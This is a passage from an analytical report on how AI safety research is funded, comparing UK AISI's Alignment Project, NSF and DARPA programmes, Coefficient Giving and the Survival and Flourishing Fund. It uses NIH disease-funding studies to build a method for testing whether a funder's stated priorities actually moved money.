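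The maximum award size puts an upper limit on concentration, which can be calculated without a list of amounts. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports awards of £50,000 to £1 million, totalling over £27 million. The five largest projects therefore received at most 18.5% of the money, compared with 23.6% for the top five in SFF's 2025 round. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for 60 such awards must be between 0.017 and 0.035. SFF's was 0.023, so the Alignment Project could be either more or less concentrated than SFF on that measure.

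These limits assume that the projects received £27 million in total. UK AISI describes that sum as "awarded", but the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology called it "available" when it announced the grants. If the projects received £20 million, the top-five share could be as high as 25%. The calculation also treats every project as a separate recipient. AISI did not limit the number of applications from one institution, so grouping the projects by university could give a higher top-five share.

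Computing power needs a separate column from cash because researchers can't pay salaries with cloud credits. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) quotes the launch announcement, which offered up to £5 million of computing as well as cash. The credits still count as support because they go to outside researchers. AISI's own research budget doesn't count as grant funding. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, and the total excludes their pay and computing, as it does spending on AI companies' internal safety teams.

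### Company and philanthropic money in a public fund

The government supplies only part of the Alignment Project's money. At the launch, the UK government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute research grants, cloud computing or investment in startups. The fund began with just over £15 million, and by February 2026 its backers had added £12 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million was nearly half of the addition and about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF and several smaller philanthropic and investment funds. OpenAI disclosed its own contribution, but Manifund notes that the fund doesn't publish what each backer gave, so outsiders can't work out how much of the money came from taxpayers, or how much is already counted in the totals for AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences.

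OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company has no influence on selection because its grant only increased the number of already vetted projects that the current round could fund. The timetable makes this plausible. AISI had set the research priorities by July 2025, took full applications until mid-October and planned to notify applicants in November, while OpenAI announced its grant the following February. OpenAI may have agreed to the grant earlier, so the dates don't rule out influence over the final list. The rules also let "certain funders", whom they don't name, apply extra scoring of their own.

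A company that supplies a fifth of a fund may have some influence even without a vote, because officials who hope for another contribution have a reason to avoid projects that would embarrass the company. There is no public evidence that officials did this in the first round, and having more backers would weaken the incentive.

The Canadian grants show that funders can share an application process without pooling their money. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that backs the Alignment Project, funded the four Canadian researchers whom Amii described through one of its own programmes. The two at Amii each receive $165,000, presumably in Canadian dollars, for one year and can extend the grant for a second. All four researchers already held CIFAR AI chairs, though they may well have been Canada's strongest applicants.

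The public fund also shares people with the organisations that philanthropists support. The project's advisory board includes Bengio, whose nonprofit received a grant, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of Coefficient's largest recipients. Geoffrey Irving was AISI's chief scientist when the project launched and now leads Resolution, which Coefficient funds. The advisers guide the fund's research focus, but they have no vote on applications under the published rules, and AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage. These ties don't suggest wrongdoing, but they do mean that a new public funder adds less independent judgement than its separate budget might imply.

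### Programmes in the United States and smaller British funds

The National Science Foundation (NSF) mixed public and philanthropic money two years before AISI did. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals, due in May 2023 and January 2024, for AI systems that could withstand extreme events and for ways to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. ExecutiveGov reported that 11 projects would share $10.9 million, an average of just under $1 million each.

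Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for NSF to regrant through the programme. If all of it went to those 11 projects, it paid for 46% of their cost, but some may have gone to proposals from the second deadline. Adding NSF's awards to Open Philanthropy's grants would count that $5 million twice. The arrangement let Open Philanthropy use NSF's application system and its reach among university researchers, rather than having its own staff find and assess each project.

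AI Forge, the newer American programme, favours universities even more explicitly. DARPA and NSF developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that works with AI companies on testing and standards. In June 2026 DARPA issued a request for information asking American universities, including military academies, to describe their relevant research. The request was meant to help design the programme and offered no funding.

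Each institution could send only one authorised response, according to *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade. Universities therefore had to collect and select material from their own researchers first. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* gave staff until 16 June, six days before the federal deadline, and 250 words to describe their achievements. Researchers outside a university had no way to respond.

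Govly, a site that lists government contracts, gives the expected size of an AI Forge project as $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year. Even the smallest would be larger than the average Alignment Project grant, which is about £450,000 ($600,000) if the full £27 million went to the 60 projects. NSF said a nonprofit would administer the forum linking universities, companies and government, and planned to launch it in summer 2026. The project sizes are only planned, so it isn't yet known how evenly the programme will divide its money.

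AISI has also run two programmes with much smaller maximum grants. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and public services from AI-related risks, so the programme cost at most £4 million. The Challenge Fund offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits worldwide. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, applicants had to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition discourages researchers from replacing philanthropic grants with public ones, though assessors can hardly check it.

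### Whether public money spreads more widely

Public programmes divide their money more evenly than Coefficient does, mainly because they cap each award. Manifund reports that Coefficient's AI safety grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. A foundation could divide its money just as evenly by capping its awards, and SFF comes close without a cap, so this evenness is weak evidence about whether officials choose recipients better.

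The ceiling also has a drawback, because a £1 million grant can pay for a small team for a year or two but can't set up a large independent laboratory. The public model suits alignment research if the field mostly needs many separate ideas, but if it needs big teams with expensive computing, dividing the same budget among 60 projects could leave all of them too small.

Public money shifts funding towards universities and seems to widen the range of academics who receive it. The Alignment Project's grants cover mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and it invited applications from people who had never worked on alignment. An economist can answer an open call without knowing anyone at Coefficient. But the rules exclude much of what AI safety nonprofits do, including training newcomers, lobbying and covering running costs not tied to a single project, so those groups depend on philanthropists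 as much as before.

The sums are also now small compared with the largest donor's. When the Alignment Project launched, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The publication disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder. On that narrow definition, the new fund's £15 million (about $20 million) was more than Open Philanthropy had given in a year. Coefficient's funding has since grown much faster than the government fund. Adding the fund's full £27 million to the field's expected 2026 funding would lower Coefficient's share only from 54% to 53%.

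### When a government changes its plans

A government funder can withdraw an announced grant round before anyone applies. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said that the Alignment Project's second round would open that summer, and in March UK AISI still expected this in *Our priority research areas*. By August, UK AISI said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason on the project's website, but said it expected to run other academic grant programmes. Any researcher who had delayed a project for the second round had no claim on the money, because announcing a round doesn't commit the funder to running it.

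A new administration can also give an existing field of research a different purpose. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme, with CAISI and NSF, on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attacks). DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) quotes that instruction. In January 2026 the agency held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and AI officials from the defence department, and drew on it to choose the research problems. The request to universities followed in June 2026, eleven months after the plan.

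The earlier NSF programme had a broader civilian purpose. NSF presented it as a way to make progress in AI go "hand in hand with user safety", and its partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes the new programme as a way to produce breakthroughs in AI for national security. Both programmes cover robustness, so much of the technical work could be the same. A researcher who studies how models withstand attack could fit either programme, but someone working on harm to ordinary consumers would find it much harder to fit the new one.

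The older programme's last deadline passed a year before the new administration took office, and the change of government didn't cancel it. The change did alter the next programme's purpose and who helped define its problems. The instruction that DARPA quotes lists the three subjects but no amount of money, so launching AI Forge at almost any size would satisfy it.

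## How to test whether a stated priority moved money

A stated priority is a dated public statement of what a funder intends to fund more, less or not at all. Many are as hard to check as the instruction behind AI Forge, but others are precise enough to compare with the grant records.

### What different statements allow

A stated priority is easiest to test when it specifies a topic and an amount of money. In January 2026, for example, the US Congress announced an agreement to add $100 million for dementia research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to the Alzheimer's Association's *Congress Renews Commitment to Alzheimer's and Dementia Research with $100 Million Increase* (2026). Once NIH reports its dementia spending for the year, anyone can compare it with the previous year's figure and see whether it rose by $100 million.

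An expected range is nearly as useful as a single figure if the range is narrow. A funder that expects to put $20 million to $60 million into a topic and then gives $25 million has stayed within its range, but it may have given $25 million the year before too.

An exclusion sets a target of zero, so a single new grant for the excluded work breaks it. But an exclusion moves money only if the funder would otherwise have supported that work. For example, the Alignment Project's ban on spending grants on lobbying redirected money only if AISI would otherwise have paid for some.

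Ranked lists are harder to test. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security for importance, and for how much progress another $10 million over two years would bring. Of the 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one area. Each area's score was the product of its two average ratings. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, based on three ratings of importance and four of expected progress. O'Brien and colleagues call the results "directional".

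If a funder adopted this list, one could check whether areas near the top gained more funding than those near the bottom, but the ranking includes no target for how much more. Eight areas scored high on importance and low on tractability at $10 million, probably because they need larger and longer programmes. A funder could spend most of its money on one of these areas without contradicting the list.

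A general theme is close to untestable. A very wide range of grants would fit the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience", for example.

### Calculating responsiveness

The test begins with saving a copy of the statement and recording its date, the period it covers and whether it refers to commitments or disbursements. Staff sometimes announce a priority after they have approved the grants that fit it, so grants approved before the statement belong in the baseline, even if the funder posted them later.

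The next step is to decide which grants count as which topic before looking at the totals. Someone who already knows the totals can sort the borderline grants to get either answer. A call for proposals may also be broader than the priority that prompted it. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked NIH for research on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call for "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens", which also covered many other viruses and bacteria. Counting the whole call as Zika research would exaggerate the response.

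The baseline is the topic's share of the money before the statement, preferably averaged over two or three years so that one large grant doesn't distort it. Responsiveness is then the change in the share divided by the change the funder announced:

R = (s₁ − s₀) / (s* − s₀)

Responsiveness is R = (s₁ − s₀)/(s* − s₀), where s₀ is the baseline share, s* the announced share and s₁ the share afterwards. For example, an invented fund gives 60% of its money to topic A and 40% to topic B. It announces that it will reverse the split, and the next year it gives 55% to A and 45% to B. Topic B gained 5 of the promised 20 percentage points, so R is 5/20, or 0.25. A value of 1 means the funder did what it announced, 0 means the share did not change, and a negative value means it changed in the opposite direction. If the funder announced a range, R should be calculated for both ends. R is not worth calculating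 when the announced change is only a point or two, because one ordinary grant could change the result drastically.

The test has to use each topic's share of the budget, because a growing budget can make every topic look like a priority. If the invented fund also doubled from $100 million to $200 million, topic B's money would rise from $40 million to $90 million. The fund could truthfully say it had more than doubled its support for B, but $40 million of the $50 million increase would have come from budget growth alone, with no change in B's share, and only $10 million from the change in priorities.

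The final comparison is with funders that announced nothing. If their share for topic B rose by 4 points over the same year, perhaps because more good applicants appeared, the announcement accounts for only 1 of the invented fund's 5 points, and R falls to 0.05. This comparison is weak in AI safety because there are few funders and they watch one another. Smaller funders might leave a topic to a large one that has just announced an interest in it, which would make the announcement look more effective than it was. Or they might follow the large funder into the topic, which would hide a real effect.

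### Money already promised

A funder that wants to change direction still has to pay for the grants it has already approved. Suppose the invented fund has committed 80% of its budget at the old 60/40 split. Those commitments give topic B 32% of the total budget (40% of 80%). If the fund gives B all the remaining money, B's share reaches 52%, a gain of 12 points out of the promised 20, so the fund's responsiveness can be no higher than 0.6. The fund could have reached its target in the first year only if earlier grants took up no more than two-thirds of the budget.

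The same arithmetic changes the verdict on the 55/45 result. B already had 32 fixed points, so to reach 45% it must have received 13 of the 20 free points, or 65% of the free money. The fund had promised 60%, so it did slightly more than it announced with the money it could still direct. Slow change, in this case a responsiveness of 0.25, is therefore not proof that a fund was unwilling to change.

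If the fund instead gives B 60% of the free money each year, and a fifth of the old grants expire annually, B's share rises by four percentage points a year, from 40% to 60% in the fifth year. A growing fund can move faster. With $80 million in old commitments and a budget that has doubled to $200 million, it could reach its target immediately by giving B 73% of the free money.

Commitments on this scale are realistic. Cowen's old article on NIH's finances, *Long-Term NIH Grants Raise Doubts*, quoted an estimate that grants from previous years took up about 85% of the agency's budget. At that level, the invented fund could move at most 9 of its 20 points in a year. But some commitments are less binding than others. Before 2025, NIH typically approved projects for several years, often four or five, but committed the money about 12 months at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service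 (2026). An outsider therefore needs to know whether a funder had committed money for the later years or only expected to pay for them.

This allowance applies only when spending is counted by payment date or spread over each grant's term. In a list organised by award date, earlier commitments take up none of the current year's total, so subtracting them would excuse the funder for a constraint that doesn't affect that total.

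### New recipients or new labels

A topic's share can also rise because old recipients describe the same work in new words. Recipient turnover helps to detect this. Take each recipient's share of the money in two successive years, keep the smaller of the two, add these up over all recipients, and subtract the sum from 1:

T = 1 − Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are recipient i's shares in the first and second year. Suppose a fund gives three organisations 50%, 30% and 20% of its money. The next year they receive 40%, 30% and nothing, and a newcomer gets the remaining 30%. Adding up the smaller of each recipient's two shares gives 0.70, so turnover is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Turnover is 0 if every recipient keeps the same share and 1 if the fund replaces all its recipients.

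Turnover limits how much of a shift new recipients can explain. If topic B gained 5 percentage points while turnover was only 0.02, or 2 points, at least 3 of the points gained came from organisations whose grants changed category. These organisations may have changed their work, as the funder hoped, or only their grant titles. Comparing their staff, proposals and publications before and after the change can show which.

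Listing grants by award date also makes turnover look higher than it is. An organisation that receives a three-year grant appears in the list once and then disappears for two years, although its funding never stopped. Spreading each grant over its term avoids this, as does comparing two three-year periods instead of two single years.

### Did NIH's money follow disease?

Medical research has much longer records than AI safety. In the 1990s, members of Congress complained that NIH's spending on particular diseases didn't match the harm those diseases caused. Congress asked the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, for a review, and in 1998 the institute recommended that NIH give this harm more weight.

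Gross, Anderson and Powe published the best-known measurement the following year. They compared NIH's 1996 spending on 29 conditions with several measures of burden. Funding was unrelated to the number of people who had a disease or the number who newly developed it. The best predictor was disability-adjusted life years, an estimate of the healthy years that people lose to illness and early death, which explained 39% of the variation in funding. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received relatively generous funding whichever measure was used to predict it, but for some other diseases, whether funding looked generous depended on the measure.

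*NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the exercise for the same 29 conditions with 2006 spending. Burden explained 33% of the variation in funding, down from 39%. AIDS received about $2.5 billion more than its burden predicted, and depression $719 million less. With only 29 conditions, the fall could easily be noise, so the safe reading is that the match between funding and burden hadn't improved in the decade. A change in definitions alone could shift the figure about as much, since burden explained 27% of the variation under NIH's newer accounting method and 34% under the old one.

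These studies don't measure NIH's responsiveness, because the 1998 recommendation came from outside and set no target shares. They also compare funding levels, but testing whether a priority moved money requires comparing changes in funding. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) comes closer. Across 46 diseases, 2008 spending explained 88% of the variation in 2019 spending, while 2019 burden explained 29%. The change in a disease's burden was almost uncorrelated with the change in its funding (0.08).

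That last number is the strongest evidence of inertia, although some of the largest changes went in the expected direction. HIV/AIDS's share of the national burden fell by 40%, and its inflation-adjusted funding by 19%. For drug use disorders, the share of burden rose by 58% and funding by 25%.

Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013) reached a more favourable conclusion. Using 2008 data on 107 diseases, they found a strong relationship between NIH funding and both deaths and hospitalisations. They had more diseases than Gross or Gillum, and spending data that NIH had categorised consistently across its institutes. But one year of data can't show whether funding changes when disease burden changes, so their result is compatible with Ballreich's. They also found some evidence that applied grants, especially for clinical trials, were more responsive than other kinds, and suggested that such grants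 act as "safety valves" for political pressure.

Dementia is the clearest case of a priority that moved NIH money. Between 2008 and 2019, its annual funding rose from $530 million to $2,398 million, adjusted for inflation. NIH's total budget grew so little that keeping dementia's old share would have added only about $24 million, so nearly all of the rise came from a change in priorities. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) traces that change to a political decision in 2016.

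Dementia's share of the disease burden had hardly changed, so the increase weakened the match between funding and burden. A funder can closely follow an announcement that itself poorly reflects need. Some of the increase was also relabelling. Carter and Gevorkian cite a report that researchers mentioned Alzheimer's in barely related grants to get the new money, though nobody seems to know how much of the $1.9 billion this accounts for.

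### How pressure from Congress reaches a grant

Dementia research received a large, explicit budget increase, but Congress more often uses a "soft earmark", a passage in a spending bill's accompanying report that urges NIH to support research on a particular disease. Hegde and Sampat's *Can Private Money Buy Public Science* (2015) examined lobbying and NIH funding for 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008. Lobbying by patient groups brought more soft earmarks, especially when deaths had risen or the science had advanced. NIH then appeared to respond by inviting proposals on those diseases, but its grants for unsolicited proposals did not show the same response.

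Lobbying had a modest effect on NIH funding. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the effect at 3–15% of the agency's new spending on rare diseases, which made up less than a third of NIH grants each year. Anyone looking only at total spending would probably miss it, so targeted calls are worth checking separately.

A test should also cover every funding category to find out which ones lost money, because funders' announcements usually name the topics that will gain. According to the Los Angeles Times (2012), a study by Best found that diseases with more advocacy gained research money at the expense of diseases whose patients couldn't afford to lobby, such as cervical cancer and sickle cell disease.

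### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

Even a funder with uncommitted money and a clear target needs people willing to do the work. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to move biomedical scientists to a new topic. He studied NIH calls for applications that each set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject. He measured how closely each call's text resembled each scientist's earlier publications, then looked at who applied. If scientists apply for money to study familiar topics but pass it up for unfamiliar ones, their choices show how much money they would give up to avoid switching.

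Researchers valued staying one standard deviation closer to their earlier work about as much as a fourfold increase in the NIH funding they could expect. That distance is smaller than it sounds. Myers gives the example of a virologist who had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

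In a summary for general readers, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, more than any common type of NIH grant provides. The amount of money offered mattered much less than familiarity. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call affected applications roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

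Myers also checked whether the grants changed what the winners did. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and on subjects closer to the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. So a funder may have to keep paying for a lasting change. The targeted calls may still have been worth their cost, since Myers found they attracted more productive scientists.

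### What carries over to AI safety

The method used for NIH applies to AI safety funding better than the NIH numbers do. NIH works through 27 institutes and centres, peer review and annual negotiations with Congress, while Coefficient Giving needs far fewer approvals and expects its commitments to more than double in 2026. NIH's inertia is therefore a weak justification for a large AI safety funder keeping the same funding shares, since most of its money is new.

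Myers's $4 million figure shouldn't be applied to AI safety either. Biomedical laboratories often own equipment that costs over $100,000 apiece and suits only certain work, while many AI safety researchers need little more than computing power, which they can use for another topic the next day. The field is also young enough that a funder can change its direction by training newcomers instead of persuading established researchers to switch. But expertise and personal interest still tie people to their subjects, so a call for proposals on a topic few people study will probably attract few strong applicants and some relabelled old projects. Low responsiveness may then reflect a shortage of people, so it helps to know how many applications the funder received and rejected.

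A donor to a private foundation can tell the staff what to fund, so lobbying through Congress has no close equivalent there. AI safety also lacks a measure of need like disability-adjusted life years. O'Brien and colleagues' survey is perhaps the nearest substitute, but it has only a handful of ratings per topic, too few to establish how much money each topic needs. Outsiders can test whether an AI safety funder followed its stated priorities, but they have no comparable way to test whether those priorities were right.

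The NIH studies could compare dozens of diseases, but an AI safety funder may have five or six categories and one relevant announcement, which is too few for a meaningful statistical test. Because such a funder makes few grants, a single large one can also dominate the result. If a $1 billion budget included one $160 million grant for topic B, the size of Coefficient's grant to Resolution, and the rest were still split 60/40 between A and B, topic B's share would rise from 40% to 49.6%. Against an announced target of 60%, responsiveness would be 0.48 with that grant and zero without it. Any result for such a funder should therefore include both figures.

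## What happened after funders announced priorities

AI safety funders rarely attach a number to a priority, so outsiders can seldom apply the full responsiveness formula. They can still learn a good deal from grant records about whether money moved and in which direction. Coefficient Giving is the most important case because it spends the most and its staff have admitted that its grants once lagged behind their own views.

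### Coefficient Giving's turn to technical research

In October 2024, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum added up the technical AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) had made that year. They totaled $28 million, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do and how they behave. That left about $9 million for all other technical research, such as working out what happens inside a model or finding safer ways to train one. Transformer later estimated a similar amount, about $12 million, for alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The October count must have missed some grants, since the year had more than two months left and the funder often lists grants late.

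In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they had been "slow to act" on their view that progress in AI was raising the returns to technical safety work, and that they were "now playing catch-up". They were glad that AISTOF had funded such work independently before they expanded in 2025. Their review of 2024 had already acknowledged the delay.

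Organisations rarely exaggerate their own mistakes, so the admission is good evidence that the money lagged. But the post was an appeal to other donors, and an example of Open Philanthropy missing something helped its argument that the field needed more funders. The admission also omits when staff formed their view, which is needed to measure the delay, and what share of funding they thought technical work should get, which is the denominator in the responsiveness formula.

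### The 2025 call for proposals

The announcement closest to a target was Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), a call for technical research in early 2025. Staff expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and had "substantially more" available if the applications were good enough. The call listed 21 research areas. Seven concerned ways to make models more transparent, five concerned attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, and five concerned sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model that pretends during training to share its developers' aims. Two others were theoretical, and two were more speculative.

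Staff starred eight areas they were especially eager to fund, including four of the five on attacks. They warned they would set a high bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots" for aligning systems far more capable than people. Only three of the 21 areas had evaluations or benchmarks in their names, though Open Philanthropy was running a separate call for tests of AI capabilities. A reader of the list in 2025 would have expected a different mix of grants from the one in the October 2024 count.

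It is harder to establish whether the mix of funding changed as the list suggested. The $40 million is a target for the total, but the stars only rank the areas and don't set a target for each. An even split across the 21 areas would give the eight starred ones 38% of the money, but this is a poor baseline because some areas had far more researchers than others. A better baseline would be those eight areas' share of Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2023 and 2024.

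The size of the grants also makes results for single areas unreliable. An even split would give each area about $1.9 million, but the call allowed grants of up to $5 million. One grant of that size would raise an area's share of the money from zero to 12.5%. Comparing the starred areas, the high-bar areas and the rest as three groups makes more sense than ranking all 21.

Good Ventures' database lists grants under broad headings, so this comparison requires sorting them by hand. General support for an existing laboratory may cover half a dozen areas and would need its own category. Until someone has sorted the grants, the call is evidence of which applications staff wanted, but not of which areas gained money.

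Low spending on a starred area might also reflect a shortage of good applicants. Staff described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. They also cautioned that the list leaned towards subjects their evaluators already knew and was not meant to rank the most important research.

### Did the shares change, or only the total?

The call can explain only a small part of the growth in Coefficient Giving's funding. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, an increase of $183 million. Even if the whole $40 million was new money awarded in 2025, it would account for 22% of the increase. Coefficient expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 figure. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

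Much of the growth in Coefficient's AI funding came from a larger budget for nearly everything. Its biosecurity grants are a useful comparison because the same person leads both areas. Biosecurity received $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025. Both budgets doubled, so AI's share of the combined total barely changed, from 85% to 84%. By September 2026, biosecurity had passed $150 million for the year. If it finishes at about $190 million and AI at $1 billion, AI's share will again be 84%. Coefficient also said it was significantly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare.

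The admission of slowness was about technical research. The $168 million and $351 million totals also include security and fieldbuilding, so a rise in them could have gone to those areas instead. In 2026, however, the announced grants to Resolution, Redwood and Jacob Tsimerman's institute were all for technical research. They total at least $240 million, more than eight times the $28 million in the October 2024 count.

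Technical research has probably gained share too, although the evidence is weaker. The $28 million was 17% of Coefficient's $168 million for 2024, and the three 2026 grants alone would be 24% of $1 billion. But if grants made or listed after October 2024 brought that year's technical total to $40 million, the 2024 share would also have been 24%. Coefficient surely made other technical grants in 2026, though, which would raise that year's share.

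Funding has very likely become less tilted towards evaluations. None of the three recipients mainly builds benchmarks, so funding for other technical research rose from about $9 million in the 2024 count to at least $240 million. Funding for evaluations also rose, because part of Epoch AI's $68 million renewal will pay for more benchmarking. Even if the whole renewal counted as evaluation, it would be only 22% of the four grants' total, compared with 68% in 2024. Coefficient picked these four grants for a public post, so they are a poor sample of its whole portfolio, but they are large enough to affect the result by themselves.

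The same four grants partly show how recipients changed. Resolution and Tsimerman's institute, both new organisations, received $170 million, while Redwood and Epoch AI, which Coefficient had funded before, received $138 million. If the year's total reaches $1 billion, recipient turnover will be at least about 0.17 from the two new organisations alone, or slightly less if Coefficient had already funded Timaeus, which became part of Resolution. The change therefore involved more than old recipients relabelling their work. Part of it was also a deliberate expansion of old recipients, which Coefficient says it encouraged to propose larger plans.

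Grants have become larger too. According to Manifund's figures, the public list for Coefficient's main AI fund has 189 grants for 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 for 2026 so far, averaging $3.2 million. The 2026 average would be even higher if the list included Resolution and Redwood, though small grants added later could lower it. Coefficient says that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for catastrophic risks were made in 2026.

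Some of this would probably have happened without any change of priorities at Coefficient, because other funders grew at about the same rate. The other funders in Manifund's table go from $157 million in 2025 to $367 million in 2026, which is 2.3 times as much, compared with 2.4 times for Coefficient. These totals leave out the OpenAI Foundation and the two funds with no 2025 figure, and assume that Longview directs $75 million. Several of the 2026 figures are what funders hope to give, so the similarity in growth may be partly luck. Still, the head of Coefficient's AI work attributed the expansion to faster progress in AI and a possible wave of new donations, which any other funder could also have known about.

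The comparison can't distinguish a change of mind at Coefficient from one across the field, but it makes it hard to credit the rise to one funder's statement. The most defensible reading is that Coefficient was slow to act on its view of technical research and then moved very quickly, with a large increase in total funding and a smaller, less certain one in the share.

All these sums are commitments. Spread over their terms, the grants to Redwood and Epoch AI come to about $58 million a year instead of $138 million.

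### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimates

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes an estimate before each round of how much it will distribute. For its 2026 main round, it expected $14–28 million and recommended $63.13 million. An estimate is weaker than a promise, and exceeding it harms nobody, but it is a dated public statement that is easy to compare with the result.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its grant round into tracks, each with its own evaluators. Applicants can flag a project for the Freedom track, the Fairness track or both. *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026) put the Main track at $10–20 million, which left $2–4 million for each of the others. The results below combine SFF's figures for 2025 with Manifund's for 2026, and credit each sum to the track whose evaluators recommended it.

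| Evaluators | 2025 estimate ($m) | 2025 result ($m) | 2026 estimate ($m) | 2026 result ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom track | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness track | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Simulated average of all evaluators | none | 3.58 | none | 10.40 |
| Total | 10–20 | 34.33 | 14–28 | 63.13 |

That year's total was $35.13 million above the top of the estimate, but it would have been only $6.1 million above without the $29.03 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the second funder.

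Moskovitz also accounts for all of the growth since 2025. Jaan Tallinn was the only funder that year, when the round came to $34.33 million, and he gave $34.10 million in 2026. Crediting the growth to Moskovitz assumes that Tallinn would have given the same amount alone, which nobody can check. He might have given more if Moskovitz hadn't joined, or he might have held back money for Lightcone Commons either way.

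The arrival of a second funder doesn't explain why the estimates are so low, because the 2025 round, which Tallinn funded alone, exceeded the top of its range by 72%. Without any of its matching pledges, that round would still have reached $24.6 million. The top of the 2026 range, $28 million, was less than Tallinn had given in 2025.

An earlier round came closer to its estimate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $9–21 million in the second half of 2023, and the total was $21.29 million. That included $9.62 million from another programme, Lightspeed Grants, added at Tallinn's request. Without it, the round came to $11.67 million, well within the range. Perhaps SFF has since preferred cautious estimates because applicants who plan around a high one could be badly disappointed. Its recent estimates are better treated as closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

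### Half the money from three evaluators

The Freedom track's result is much further from its estimate than the total is. SFF's ranges implied that Freedom evaluators would direct about 14% of the money in 2026, and they directed 49%. Their share in 2025 had been 41%. Treating the implied 14% as the announced share gives a responsiveness of

R = (49.5 − 40.8) / (14.3 − 40.8) = −0.33

The negative sign means the share moved away from the one SFF had implied. The Main track did the reverse, with its evaluators' total falling by about $1.5 million while the round nearly doubled.

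The Freedom evaluators' share had already jumped before Moskovitz arrived, so his money can't be the whole explanation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) records the same three tracks for Tallinn in 2024. Freedom evaluators then accounted for $3.4 million of the $19.4 million recommended, or 17%. Most of the rise from 17% to 49% took place in 2025. If Tallinn's 2026 money had been divided in the same proportions as his 2025 money, Freedom evaluators would have directed $13.9 million of it, over three times the top of their range.

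The table groups grants by who recommended them, so it does not show that SFF spent $31 million on freedom. In 2025, SFF warned that evaluators had crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions had become less meaningful. That year, applications flagged only for Freedom received $1.11 million, about 3% of the round. Applications flagged for both Freedom and Fairness received $10.71 million, and those flagged for neither received $18.91 million. The $13.99 million listed beside "Freedom" is therefore a poor guide to SFF's priorities.

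The evaluators' relative influence over the money did change. The Freedom track has three evaluators and the Main track has six. Dividing each track's 2026 total by its number of evaluators gives about $10.4 million per evaluator on the Freedom track and $2.2 million on the Main track, compared with $4.7 million and $2.5 million in 2025.

This could have happened because the funders trusted the Freedom evaluators more, or because those evaluators saw more value in large grants, since SFF's calculation uses both. A breakdown of the 2026 sums by funder as well as by track would help. If most of Moskovitz's money was allocated according to the Freedom evaluators' judgments, the further rise in their share may reflect his preferences rather than a change in Tallinn's.

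Most of SFF's new money went into larger grants, and some went into additional grants. The number of grants rose from 88 to 115, or 31%, while the average rose from $390,000 to $549,000, or 41%. These totals may still change. SFF first announced $64.58 million for 2026 and cut that by about $1.4 million within two weeks. The totals exclude its three smaller themed rounds, worth an estimated $6–12 million, because SFF hadn't published their results by 1 November.

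### Tallinn's priorities and the 2025 grants

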